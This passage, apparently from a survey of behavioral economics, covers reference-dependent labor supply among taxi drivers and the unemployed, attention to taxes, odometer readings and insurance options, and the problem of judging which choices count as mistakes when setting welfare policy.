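Taxi drivers choose their own hours, and their earnings vary from day to day. Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler studied New York drivers in 1997. The standard model predicts that drivers will work longer on busy days, when they earn more per hour, and go home early on slow ones. In two of three samples, drivers did the opposite. Among inexperienced drivers, a 10% higher hourly wage was associated with about 10% fewer hours. The researchers proposed that drivers set a loose daily income target and stop once they reach it.

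Errors in the records could produce the same pattern, because the researchers calculated the wage by dividing income by hours. If a driver earns $240 in eight hours, the true wage is $30 an hour. If the sheet shows ten hours, the wage appears to be $24, and if it shows six, $40. Short shifts then seem well paid even if drivers ignore the wage. Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by predicting each driver's wage from what other drivers earned that day, but their method doesn't help if something such as bad weather affects both everyone's earnings and how tiring it is to drive.

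Henry Farber instead examined whether a driver stopped work for the day after each trip. In a 2005 study of 21 drivers, the decision depended mainly on how long they had worked that day, and their income so far had no clear effect. In 2008, he estimated a model with income targets and found that a driver's target would have to vary too much from day to day to be much use in predicting when the driver would stop.

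In 2011, Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng reanalyzed Farber's data with a version of Kőszegi and Rabin's model. They based each driver's targets on expected income and hours, estimated from the driver's averages for the same day of the week, rather than letting the targets vary freely. They assumed that earning less than expected and working longer than expected both count as losses. A driver then tends to stop at whichever target is reached second, which is the hours target on a good day and the income target on a bad day. An analysis that mixes good and bad days can therefore miss the effect of income, which explains how both Farber and Camerer's team could be right about their data.

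Farber concluded in 2015 that income targets mattered little for most New York taxi drivers' shifts, though his study did not settle the question. He used a much larger data set, the electronic records of taxi trips from 2009 to 2013, and found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, whether or not they had expected it.

In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021), Neil Thakral and Linh Tô used variation in when drivers earned their income within a shift. Suppose two drivers have each earned $250 after eight hours, including an unexpected $30 that one received in the second hour and the other in the eighth. If only total income mattered, they would be equally likely to stop working. Thakral and Tô found that recent earnings made drivers more likely to stop, while the effect of earlier earnings gradually faded. They explain this by proposing that the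 reference point adjusts to earnings over time, so the driver with the early windfall has come to expect a higher income for the day.

Neither a fixed daily target nor a general preference for leisure when income is higher can explain this result. The result also helps reconcile the earlier findings, since total earnings over a shift combine recent income, which matters, with older income, which no longer does. But busy periods might also tire drivers, and that effect could fade in the same way, so the interpretation depends on how well the researchers account for the intensity of recent work.

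### Unemployment benefits and past income

In the Hungarian study, DellaVigna, Attila Lindner, Balázs Reizer and Johannes Schmieder used past income as the reference point. In their model, newly unemployed people search hard for work because their income is far below that point. As they get used to the lower income, the loss shrinks and they search less, until a cut in benefits creates a new loss.

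In November 2005, Hungary changed the timing of unemployment benefits while keeping their total roughly the same. Under the old system, many workers received a constant benefit for 270 days and then a lower level of support. Under the new system, they received more for the first 90 days, less for the next 180, and then the same lower support.

After day 270, workers under both systems therefore had the same benefits ahead of them. In the standard model people look only at the future, so if the workers who are still unemployed under each system are similar, they should find jobs at the same rate. If people instead compare their income with what they recently received, those under the old system should search harder, because their benefits have just fallen by more. The researchers found that more workers left unemployment after day 270 under the old system, and that exits rose around the day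 90 benefit cut under the new one.

The rival explanation is that some workers find it easier to search than others. Those workers would leave unemployment first, so the average rate of leaving would fall even if nobody changed their effort. The model with several types of worker matched the Hungarian data this way but predicted other groups of workers much less well.

Data on when people find jobs cannot show whether the same person's search effort rises and falls. To measure this, DellaVigna, Jörg Heining, Schmieder and Simon Trenkle surveyed 6,800 unemployed Germans by text message, asking them twice a week for four months how much they had searched for work. The results, published in 2022, showed that the same people searched more as the end of their benefits approached and less afterwards. In the reference-point model, people search less as they get used to the lower income. A changing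 mix of workers cannot explain the decline, because it occurs within the same person. The researchers also found little sign that people with a job offer delayed starting work until their benefits ran out, which would have been another explanation for the spike in job-finding at that point.

In the first months of unemployment, however, job search effort stayed flat, but the simplest version of the model predicts that it will fall as people get used to living on benefits. The early fall in the job-finding rate is therefore probably due in part to the most employable workers finding work first, even if reference points explain what happens when benefits end.

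## Inattention to prices, taxes and options

Most experiments on loss aversion show participants every amount on a screen. Shoppers and insurance buyers face prices split into several parts and long lists of options, and they may overlook some of those parts or options. Someone who buys a taxed product may want it enough to pay the tax, or may have forgotten the tax. Someone who renews the same insurance plan every year may prefer it, or may never have looked at another.

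### The attention weight

Economists describe inattention to part of a price with the attention weight m. If a product has a posted price p and a less visible tax or fee t, the buyer acts as if it cost

perceived price = p + m × t

The parameter m is the share of the tax that a buyer takes into account, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). If m is 0.25, a $10 item with an 80-cent tax seems to cost $10.20, although the buyer pays $10.80.

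Researchers can measure m by comparing how demand responds to the posted price and to the tax. Suppose a shop sells 60 fewer bottles of shampoo a week when it raises the posted price by 50 cents, but only 15 fewer when the tax rises by 50 cents. The tax increase has a quarter of the effect of the price increase, so m is 0.25.

The researcher does not need to know how much people like shampoo or how erratically they choose, because both affect the responses to the tax and the price equally and cancel out of the ratio. DellaVigna gives this as an example of a sufficient statistic, a figure that lets researchers calculate a parameter without estimating a full model. The calculation assumes that people notice the whole posted price. If they notice only 80% of a price change and 20% of a tax change, the ratio is still 0.25, which overstates their attention to the tax.

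### Sales taxes in a supermarket and on beer

In most American shops, the shelf label shows the price before sales tax, and the cashier adds it at the register. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take the tax into account. They worked with a supermarket in Northern California, where the tax was 7.375%. For three weeks in early 2006, they tagged about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories with the price including tax.

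The researchers had first tested the tags with a class of students, who looked at photographs of the shelves and wrote down the total bill for two items. The share who came within 25 cents of the right answer was 18% with the ordinary tags and 75% with the new ones.

During the experiment, average weekly sales fell by 1.30 items in each tagged category and rose by 0.84 in similar untagged categories in the same store, a relative drop of 2.14. In two stores without the new tags, the same comparison showed a relative rise of 0.06. The difference between these two changes is 2.20 items, or 7.6% of normal sales.

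If the tags only reminded people of the tax, they had the same effect as raising the price by the part of the tax that people normally overlook. In these stores, a 1% price rise lowered sales by about 1.59%, so a 7.375% rise that everyone noticed would have lowered them by 11.7%. The tags lowered sales by 7.6%, so shoppers normally overlooked 7.6/11.7, or 65%, of the tax, which makes m 0.35.

This estimate is imprecise. *Attention Variation and Welfare* (Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, 2018) calculates an approximate standard error of 0.18, so m could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.7. The estimate also depends on how strongly sales respond to prices. An earlier study of the same grocery chain found that a 1% price rise lowered sales of similar products by 1% to 1.5%. If the true figure were 1%, m would be about zero. Chetty and colleagues also could not rule out that 750 unfamiliar tags simply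 put some customers off.

"Salience and Taxation: Theory and Evidence" (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) studies beer, on which most US states charge two taxes. The posted price includes the excise tax, but the cashier adds the sales tax. Between 1970 and 2003, states changed the excise tax 131 times and the sales tax 153 times. On average across the estimates, an excise tax that raised the price by 1% lowered beer consumption by 0.84%, while a sales tax of the same size lowered it by 0.03%.

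Part of the difference arises because sales tax also raises the price of other goods. About 40% of what people buy is subject to it, so a 1% sales tax makes beer only about 0.6% more expensive relative to everything else. Adjusting for this raises the response from 0.03% to 0.05%, so m is 0.05/0.84, or 0.06. This estimate is very rough, since Taubinsky and Rees-Jones put its standard error at about 0.67. Chetty and colleagues could still reject equal responses to the two taxes in their main comparisons.

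Most shoppers knew about the sales tax. Chetty and colleagues surveyed 91 customers at the supermarket, and three quarters gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point. When asked which of eight products were taxed, the median customer got seven right. Ignorance therefore explains little of the weak response, and people more likely don't think of the tax while they shop.

### Odometers and the first digit

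People can also neglect part of a number they can plainly see. In *Heuristic Thinking and Limited Attention in the Car Market*, Lacetera, Pope and Sydnor (2011) studied more than 22 million used-car sales at wholesale auctions. Cars with 79,900 to 79,999 miles sold for about $10 less than cars with a hundred fewer miles, but for about $210 more than cars with 80,000 to 80,100 miles.

In their model, buyers fully notice the first digit of the mileage and give the remaining digits a weight of m. With an m of 0.69, a car with 49,900 miles seems to have 40,000 + 0.69 × 9,900 = 46,831 miles. When the true mileage reaches 50,000, the perceived mileage jumps by about 3,100 miles to match it, and the price drops.

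The size of the drop gives an estimate of m. Cars from leasing and rental companies lost about 4.7 cents of value per mile, or $470 over 10,000 miles, and about $157 of this loss came at the threshold. In the model, the share lost at the threshold is 1 − m, so m is about 0.67. Lacetera and colleagues fitted the model to all the cars and estimated m at 0.69, with a standard error of 0.01.

They also considered other explanations for the drops:

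- Dealers bring many cars to auction just before a threshold, and these cars might be better than the ones sold just after it. But the drops remained when the researchers compared cars of the same make, model, year and body style from the same seller. They were about as large for leasing and rental companies, which did not time their sales this way.
- Warranties on some cars run out at 50,000, 60,000 or 100,000 miles. Among the major brands the researchers checked, none ran out at 20,000, 40,000, 70,000 or 80,000, where prices also dropped.
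- Something else about the used-car trade might change every 10,000 miles. In Canada, where odometers show kilometers, prices dropped at multiples of 10,000 kilometers but not at multiples of 10,000 miles.

The buyers at these auctions were professional dealers, who may not be inattentive. A dealer who knows that customers focus on the first digit will also pay more for a car with 79,900 miles. Experienced dealers were slightly more likely than others to buy cars just below a threshold, which would be odd if those cars were overpriced. Busse, Lacetera and colleagues found similar drops in the prices that final customers paid, in *Estimating the Effect of Salience in Wholesale and Retail Car Markets*. The auction estimate of m therefore probably describes these customers, even though their choices are not in the auction data.

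### How attention varies

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones measured attention to sales tax in an online experiment with 2,998 American adults. Participants stated the highest tag price they would pay for each of 20 household products. One group faced no tax, another faced the usual tax in their city, and the third faced triple that tax. All three groups then priced the same products again without tax. About a quarter of participants received a $20 budget, and the researchers carried out one of their decisions.

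Suppose someone would pay a tag price of $7.80 for a product with a 7.3% tax, and $8 if there were no tax. The tax on $7.80 is 57 cents, but the person lowered the tag price they would pay by only 20 cents, so m is 20/57, or 0.35.

People's valuations also change even without a tax. Participants who never faced one lowered the prices they were willing to pay by an average of 42 cents the second time, almost as much as the usual tax on a typical product in the experiment. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones subtracted this change from the other groups' answers, assuming that it did not depend on which tax people had faced.

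They estimated an average m of 0.25 for the usual tax and 0.48 for the tripled tax. People also paid less attention to the tax on products they valued at under $5. These estimates exclude the 29% of participants who failed questions about which tax applied. Including them lowers the averages to 0.11 and 0.29, but people still paid more attention to the tripled tax.

When m, the share of a tax that people perceive, rises with the tax, small tax changes can give a misleading estimate of m. Suppose m is 0.25 for an 80-cent tax and 0.30 for a $1 tax. The perceived tax rises from 20 to 30 cents, which is half of the 20-cent increase. A researcher who divides the response to this increase by the response to an equal price increase will estimate an m of 0.5, although m was never above 0.30. The estimate is too high because people respond to part of the increase and also notice more of the original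 80 cents.

Attention also differed between people. After the pricing tasks, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones asked those who had faced a tax whether they would have chosen higher tag prices without it. In the group with the usual tax, the 6% who said yes had an average m of 1.10. The 56% who said "maybe a little" averaged 0.44, and the average for the 38% who said no was not significantly different from zero.

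### Why the average is not enough

When people differ in attention, a tax affects which people buy a product as well as how many. Suppose an item costs $10 to make and sells for $10 plus a $1 tax. One person values it at $10.60 and another at $10.20. If both have an m of 0.5, both act as if the price were $10.50, and only the first person buys. The tax then causes a loss of 20 cents, the benefit the second person would have had from buying at $10.

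Now suppose the first person has an m of 1 and the second an m of 0. The first sees a price of $11 and does not buy, while the second sees $10 and buys. The average m, the number of sales and the tax revenue are all the same as before, but the loss is 60 cents instead of 20, because the item went to the person who values it less.

If producers' prices do not change and people choose well when there is no tax, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones show that the loss from a small tax is roughly

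½ × t² × (sales lost per $1 rise in price) × (average m² + variance of m)

For the usual tax, the square of the average is 0.25² = 0.06. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones estimate from people's answers to the survey question that the variance is at least 0.13. Including the variance makes the loss about three times as large. A researcher cannot infer the variance from sales figures alone, even knowing total demand at every combination of price and tax, because many mixtures of attentive and inattentive buyers produce the same total.

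Changes in attention have a similarly large effect. Suppose everyone has the same m and the government triples the tax. The loss becomes 9 times as large if m stays at 0.25, and 36 times as large if m rises to 0.5.

### Options that people never consider

People may also overlook whole options. Economists call the options a person compares the consideration set. Someone who never buys a brand may dislike it or may not know it exists. Researchers used to separate these explanations by asking people what they had considered, or by assuming that some variable, such as advertising, affects attention but not preferences. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, instead separate them by using how people respond to different options' prices.

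Suppose an insurance plan renews automatically unless the customer switches. If a customer compares all the plans, only the differences in price matter, so raising the price of their current plan by $100 should have the same effect as cutting the price of every rival by $100. But a customer who looks at the alternatives only when their own bill rises will not notice the rivals' price cuts.

In the table, 10% of customers switch when prices stay the same, 12% when every rival cuts its price by $100, and 18% when the current plan becomes $100 more expensive. If everyone compared all the plans, the last two figures would be equal. The two right-hand columns give the share of customers who look, multiplied by the share of those who then switch.

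| Change in price | Share who switch | If few people look | If more people look |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% × 50% | 40% × 25% |
| Every rival $100 cheaper | 12% | 20% × 60% | 40% × 30% |
| Current plan $100 more expensive | 18% | 30% × 60% | 60% × 30% |

Dividing 18% by 12% shows that the price increase made 50% more people look at the alternatives. This is true in both right-hand columns, so the researcher cannot tell from these figures how many people looked before the increase. Finding that number requires a further assumption, such as that everyone would look if their plan became expensive enough, or a specific formula for how people choose once they look.

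Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also cover a second kind of model, in which each product has its own chance of entering the consideration set, as well as models that combine the two kinds. They tested the method in a laboratory experiment where participants chose from varying subsets of ten goods. Using only the choices, they accurately estimated how often each good had been available and how much participants liked it. Standard models with a similar number of parameters gave inaccurate estimates of how participants responded to prices.

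The method depends on assumptions about what attracts attention. In the example, rivals' prices must not affect whether people look, so an advertising campaign about a price cut would distort the result. The method also assumes that people who consider an option see all its relevant features. Loss aversion could produce the same asymmetry without inattention, if people treat a higher bill from their own insurer as a loss and a saving at a rival as a gain.

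Abaluck and Adams-Prassl applied the method to Medicare Part D, the American prescription-drug insurance program, to evaluate a proposal to move people automatically to cheaper plans unless they object. More than 90% of people in the program stay in the same plan each year. If they stay because getting used to a new plan is hard, nearly everyone will object and the policy will achieve little. If they stay because they do not look at other plans, many will accept the cheaper one, but some will have to get used to it for only a small saving.

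One study found a high degree of inattention among consumers choosing plans. Moving everyone to a cheaper plan would bring almost no benefit on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

### Why people stay in a bad insurance plan

The same question arises in Benjamin Handel's study of health insurance at an American firm. Most employees whose plan had become clearly worse than another stayed in it, and Handel modeled this as the result of a large switching cost.

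Handel could estimate the size of this cost because new employees had to choose a plan, while existing employees kept their old one if they did nothing. If the two groups have similar health and tastes, new employees' choices show what existing employees would choose without a plan to fall back on. The difference between the groups measures how strongly people stick to their current plan, but it does not reveal why they do so. There are at least four possible reasons:

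- Switching may be a real hassle, because people have to compare plans, fill in forms and learn new rules.
- People may not have noticed that prices had changed.
- They may have meant to switch but procrastinated until the deadline passed.
- They may have compared the plans but misunderstood them, for example by assuming that a higher premium must buy better coverage.

Suppose that 20% of people switch when their plan is $1,000 worse than another, and 35% switch when it is $2,000 worse. If everyone is attentive, 15% of people have switching costs between $1,000 and $2,000. If nobody has switching costs, the additional 15% may be people who notice only the larger difference. A researcher can match any set of switching rates that rises with the price difference by choosing either the right pattern of attention or the right distribution of switching costs alone.

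In a 2018 article, Handel and Joshua Schwartzstein divided such explanations into two groups. Frictions are real costs of obtaining and using information, which a sensible person would take into account. Mental gaps are errors in how people look for information, pay attention to it or interpret it. Handel and Schwartzstein argued that choice data alone often cannot separate the two, though they have different policy implications. Suppose a person acts as if switching plans cost them $2,000. If this cost is a real hassle, forcing them into a plan that saves $1,000 leaves them $1,000 worse off. If they had not noticed the better plan, they gain the full $1,000.

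Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) similarly write in *Behavioral Public Economics* that choices reveal only limited information about the parameters of biased-choice models in general, so researchers who want to recover preferences have to describe the biases fairly simply.

Researchers can use other kinds of data to narrow down why people don't switch. They can send reminders to a random group, which should help people who have not noticed a price change but not those who find switching a hassle. They can also ask people what they know. Handel and Jonathan Kolstad surveyed employees at a large firm and linked the answers to their insurance choices. Employees who knew less about a high-deductible plan were less likely to choose it. When the researchers left this knowledge out of their model, they overestimated how much employees disliked risk.

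### When ignoring information makes sense

Ignoring information can be the best choice if finding or using it takes more effort than it is worth. Economists call this rational inattention, a theory that Christopher Sims developed in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The theory explains inattention to small taxes well. Chetty and colleagues consider someone who spends $1,000 on a product and ignores a 10% sales tax. If a 1% price rise normally reduces purchases by 1%, this person buys about $100 too much. The extra purchases are worth between 0% and 10% less than they cost, or 5% on average, so the mistake costs only $5.

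This cost rises with the square of the tax, so tripling the tax makes the mistake cost about nine times as much. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones found that people in their experiment were more attentive to tripled taxes, as the theory predicts. They note that results elsewhere are mixed, including one experiment in which people underreacted to complex tax changes by a similar proportion whatever the size of the change.

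The evidence from used cars is mixed too. Lacetera and colleagues found that buyers were more attentive to the later digits of the odometer reading on low-mileage cars, where each mile matters more. But buyers were not much more attentive for models that lose value quickly, where each mile also matters more. The average cost of the inattention was about $75, which seems high given how easy an odometer is to read.

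Even ignoring a better insurance plan that would save $1,000 can be rational, because people do not know about the saving until they look. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of saving $1,000 expects to gain $50, and may reasonably decide that this is not worth an evening reading brochures. To judge whether the inattention was rational, a researcher therefore needs to know what people expected to find.

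Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved in 2015 that a researcher cannot explain every mistake by assuming a high enough cost of attention. They use what they call state-dependent choice data, which record how often a person chooses each option in each possible situation. For example, a participant sees 100 red and blue balls on a screen and has to say which color is in the majority. The researcher records how often the participant says "red" when most balls are red and when most are blue.

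Caplin and Dean derived two conditions that such data satisfy if and only if some cost of attention can explain the choices.

One condition is that people make the best use of the information they have. Suppose each color is equally likely to be in the majority, and a participant answers correctly two thirds of the time in either case. A correct "red" pays $30 and a correct "blue" pays $10. When the participant says "blue", there is a one-third chance that red is right. Saying "blue" is therefore worth two thirds of $10, or $6.67, on average, while saying "red" would be worth one third of $30, or $10. The participant has already made the effort to pay attention, so that effort cannot explain this mistake.

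The other condition is that people direct their attention to where it is most valuable. Suppose a participant is right 80% of the time when a correct answer pays $5, and 70% of the time when it pays $20. The participant earns an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.7 × 20 = $18 from the two tasks together. Swapping the two levels of attention would raise the average to 0.7 × 5 + 0.8 × 20 = $19.50 for the same total effort, so the original pattern cannot be optimal, no matter how much effort attention takes.

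If the participant is instead right 70% of the time for $5 and 80% of the time for $20, the data are consistent with the theory. The extra 10 percentage points of accuracy would be worth 50 cents in the first task and $2 in the second. Since the participant makes the extra effort only for the larger prize, that effort must cost between 50 cents and $2.

In experiments of this kind, Dean and Nathaniel Neligh found that participants adjusted their attention to the rewards broadly as the theory predicts. But the results did not fit the most common formula for the effort that attention takes, which is based on Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The formula implies that telling 49 red balls from 51 is as easy as telling 10 from 90, because it depends only on the probabilities and not on how similar the screens look.

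These tests show whether some cost of attention could explain a person's choices, but a person with a fixed habit of attending more to large amounts can pass them too. The researcher must also know which option was best on each occasion and how much was at stake. Researchers can know this in a laboratory, but usually not from an insurer's records, because the best plan depends on each customer's health, tastes and expectations.

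## Deciding which choices are mistakes

Someone plans on Sunday to exercise on Monday, but on Monday stays at home. They have learned nothing in between, and exercising would be as tiring as they expected. With enough choices like these, an economist can estimate the person's β. To say whether the person should have exercised, the economist also has to decide whether to go by Sunday's choice or Monday's.

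Suppose exercising on Monday causes this person discomfort worth $10 and later gives them health benefits worth $15. Their β is 0.6 and their δ is 1. On Sunday both effects are in the future, so exercising is worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = $3 and the person plans to go. On Monday the discomfort is immediate, so exercising is worth 0.6 × 15 − 10 = −$1 and the person skips it.

The 0.6 means that discomfort has 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as much weight relative to health on Monday as on Sunday. Economists usually say that the person gives too much weight to discomfort on Monday. But Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that the same model fits someone who judges well in the moment and over-intellectualizes about the future. In that case, the health benefit is really worth only $9, and the person overvalues it on Sunday. Both accounts predict the same choices on both days, so choice data cannot distinguish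 between them.

### The long-run criterion

Many economists judge the choice by the person's preference on Sunday. They keep the estimated model but set β to 1, a standard known as the long-run criterion. Exercising is then worth 15 − 10 = $5, and skipping it is a mistake. One argument for this standard is that the person would also have chosen exercise on any earlier day, and prefers to skip it only on the day when the discomfort is immediate.

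Economists have used the criterion to calculate taxes on cigarettes and potato chips. If a cigarette causes later harm worth h, a smoker with present bias neglects (1 − β) × h of it, and a tax of that size corrects the choice. By the same reasoning, the ideal subsidy for exercising on Monday is 0.4 × $15 = $6, paid immediately. If Monday's choice is the right standard, the ideal subsidy is zero, even though the estimate of β is the same.

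Bernheim and Taubinsky are skeptical of the criterion. Outside addiction, they find little evidence that people misunderstand anything when they choose in the moment. They note that many cultures value living in the present, and that people on their deathbeds rarely regret spending too few hours at the office. They suggest that some economists may support the criterion out of "type-A paternalism", in which successful workaholics impose their values on others.

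Demand for commitment does not show which choice is a mistake. A person who signs a contract on Sunday that penalizes them for skipping exercise on Monday is choosing from Sunday's point of view. Treating the contract as proof that Monday's choice is wrong assumes that Sunday's view is the correct one.

Choices made in advance can also conflict with each other. Several studies found that the weather affects decisions that have no immediate consequences. Someone deciding on a Sunday whether to exercise later might therefore plan to do so if it is sunny but not if it is raining. Setting β to 1 does not help an economist choose between those two plans.

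### Rankings that hold in every admissible situation

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a standard that does not require choosing between the person's Sunday and Monday decisions. The economist first decides which choice situations should count in judging the person's welfare, then ranks option x above option y only if the person never chooses y in those situations when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel call this ranking the unambiguous choice relation.

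They proved that only this ranking meets three requirements. It must contain no cycles, such as x above y, y above z, and z above x. It must put x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available. And it must never put another available option above one the person chose in an admissible situation, since the economist should already have excluded any choice known to be a mistake.

If both days are admissible, this standard gives no ranking of exercising and skipping, because the person chooses each of them once. Adding money that arrives well after Monday shows how far the ambiguity extends:

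| Options | Sunday's choice | Monday's choice | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, or skip | Exercise | Skip | No ranking |
| Exercise and get $2 later, or skip | Exercise | Exercise | Exercise with $2 |
| Exercise, or skip and get $3 later | Exercise | Skip | No ranking |
| Exercise, or skip and get $6 later | Skip | Skip | Skip with $6 |

On Sunday, the person would give up as much as $5, paid later, to exercise. On Monday, they would have to be offered at least $1.67, also paid later, to go. The economist can therefore say only that exercising is worth between −$1.67 and $5 to this person.

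To narrow the range, the economist needs a reason to exclude one of the choices. Identifying biased choices by comparing them with true preferences, and then inferring true preferences from unbiased choices, would be circular. Bernheim and Taubinsky avoid this by defining mistakes in terms of what people understand. They count a choice as a mistake if it rests on a misunderstanding of the options or their consequences, given the information the person has, and the person would choose differently in another situation without such a misunderstanding.

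By this definition, Monday's choice is a mistake if the person wrongly believes on Monday that one session does nothing for their health. Sunday's plan is the mistake if they forgot, when making it, how tired they always are after work. Impatience on Monday is not a misunderstanding, so it gives no reason to exclude Monday's choice.

Such evidence exists for addiction. Addictive drugs disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so an addict who sees a cue associated with the drug overestimates how rewarding the drug will be. Bernheim and Rangel argued in 2004 that economists should therefore disregard choices addicts make when they see these cues, but the argument does not extend to ordinary impatience.

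### Informed people as the benchmark

When people lack facts, economists can compare their choices with those of people who know more. In a 2015 study that Bernheim and Taubinsky describe, Bronnenberg and colleagues found that doctors and pharmacists were less likely than other shoppers to buy branded drugs when a cheaper, chemically equivalent version was available. In a survey about headache remedies, they named the active ingredient correctly 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the general population. Their purchases suggest what other shoppers would buy if they knew as much, provided the experts do not have different tastes.

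Researchers can avoid the problem of different tastes by informing people and observing whether they change their choices. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) did this with light bulbs in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*. Many countries were banning traditional incandescent bulbs, partly on the grounds that buyers overlooked the cost of electricity. A compact fluorescent bulb used a quarter as much electricity and saved about $40 over its life. But fluorescent bulbs contained mercury and were slow to warm up, so people who bought incandescents might have had good reasons.

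The experiment had 1,533 participants from a nationally representative American panel. Each had $10 to spend and chose between one fluorescent bulb and four incandescents at 15 relative prices. Both packages normally cost about $4. A randomly chosen group then learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, and answered a quiz question about the difference. The control group read unrelated facts about light bulbs. Most participants made the 15 choices before and after this step, and the researchers carried out one of each person's choices.

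On average, the information raised the amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulb relative to the incandescents by $2.30. When the packages cost the same, 77% of people who received the information chose the fluorescent bulb, about 12 percentage points more than in the control group, and the rest still preferred incandescents.

Allcott and Taubinsky then treated informed choices as the measure of welfare. They assumed that the information corrected ignorance and inattention and had no other effect, such as making people feel pressured to choose the efficient bulb. To check for such pressure, they also told some participants about that bulb's mercury and slow warm-up, and found about the same effect. They still consider the assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of the approach.

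The table shows what happens as a subsidy for the fluorescent bulb increases. The third column shows how much more the people who switch valued the incandescents than the fluorescent bulb before they were informed, and the fourth shows how much the information raised the value such people put on the fluorescent bulb.

| Change in policy | Share of packages that switch | Initial preference for incandescents | Effect of information | Gain per switch |
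|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy to $1 | 12.6% | $0.50 | $2.11 | $1.61 |
| $1 to $2 | 5.2% | $1.50 | $2.16 | $0.66 |
| $2 to $3 | 2.8% | $2.50 | $3.41 | $0.91 |
| $3 to $4 | 3.0% | $3.50 | $1.77 | −$1.73 |
| $10 to a ban | 4.3% | $15 | $1.77 | −$13.23 |

The first dollar of a subsidy for fluorescent bulbs changes the choices of people who only slightly preferred incandescents and would prefer fluorescents if they knew the costs. Beyond $3, the subsidy mostly changes the choices of people who would still want incandescents if they knew the costs. The best subsidy was therefore about $3. A ban on incandescents would make people worse off by an average of $0.44 per package sold.

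The result for the ban depends heavily on the last row of the table. The people in that row chose incandescents at every price offered, so Allcott and Taubinsky had to assume how strongly they preferred them. If the assumed figure is $12 instead of $15, the loss from a ban falls to $0.34. The information may also have left some biases in place. Many informed people valued the two packages about equally, which is surprising if they fully understood the $40 saving. A rough calculation that treats this as a further bias gives a gain from the ban of $1.22 per package.

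In a second experiment, shoppers in a home improvement chain's stores received similar information, but it had no significant effect on which bulbs they bought. These shoppers may be less biased than the online participants, or they may have taken in less of the information.

An informed benchmark is less useful for the person who skips exercise, because someone who knows the health benefits can still plan on Sunday to exercise on Monday and then stay home. In a study of sugary drinks, the benchmark was people who knew a lot about nutrition and who, by their own and their spouses' accounts, did not drink more than they should. Bernheim and Taubinsky note that using this benchmark implicitly adopts the long-run criterion. Comparing other consumers with this group removes the effect of ignorance, but the benchmark removes the effect of impatience only by assuming that it is an error.

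### Whether the pain of a loss counts

Loss aversion raises a similar question. Suppose a person with linear utility and a λ of 1.8 refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, because they value the gamble at 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 1.8 × 100 = −$35. If losing $100 really would hurt as much as winning $180 would please them, they are right to refuse, and any measure of their welfare should include λ.

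But they may get over the loss sooner than they expect. If losing $100 would hurt only as much as winning $100 would please them, the gamble is worth $5 to them, and they refuse it because they overestimate the pain of losing. By Bernheim and Taubinsky's definition this could be a mistake, since the person misunderstands what the choice will lead to. The refusal looks the same whether or not the forecast is right, because it depends only on the pain the person expects.

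To tell these cases apart, a researcher could ask people how they expect a loss to feel and later ask how it felt. The answers can be hard to interpret. Someone who rates their happiness at 4 out of 7 both before a loss and a month after it may have recovered, or may now mean something different by a 4.

Some researchers remove loss aversion from the model they estimate. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a 2001 proposal by Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's earlier answers to questions about hypothetical health risks. Bleichrodt and colleagues would use these answers to estimate a model with loss aversion and probability weighting, then take both out and choose the treatment that the corrected model favors.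 Taking out loss aversion sets λ to 1, just as the long-run criterion sets β to 1. If the patient would suffer more from a decline in health than they would enjoy an equal improvement, the correction removes something they care about.

Infante and colleagues also cite a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. Students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Everyone could go home with either a mug or money. If the unpleasantness of giving up a mug is part of the outcome, the two groups faced different outcomes, and both valuations could be right. Otherwise, at least one valuation is wrong, but economists cannot tell which from the choices. For a person who gave both answers, Bernheim and Rangel's standard implies only that the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12.

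### The inner rational agent

An economist who sets β or λ to 1 assumes that the person has consistent preferences underneath the bias. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The economist uses the psychology of the shell to explain errors, but offers no psychological account of how the inner agent forms its preferences. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect that a person's thinking would produce consistent preferences without the errors.

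"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" gives the example of Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. It compares him with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but these facts may not determine how he should weigh enjoyment against health. If his reasoning leaves the question open, he makes no error by following his inclination, and because he has the same feelings as Joe, his choice may also depend on the display.

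The person who skips exercise could likewise know exactly how unpleasant and how healthy it would be, and still weigh the two differently on Sunday and Monday. Perfect self-control would let them carry out either choice, but they would still have to decide which one to make.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, a household that pays more because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake. Price gives an objective ranking of the tariffs, but exercise and rest have no comparable ranking.

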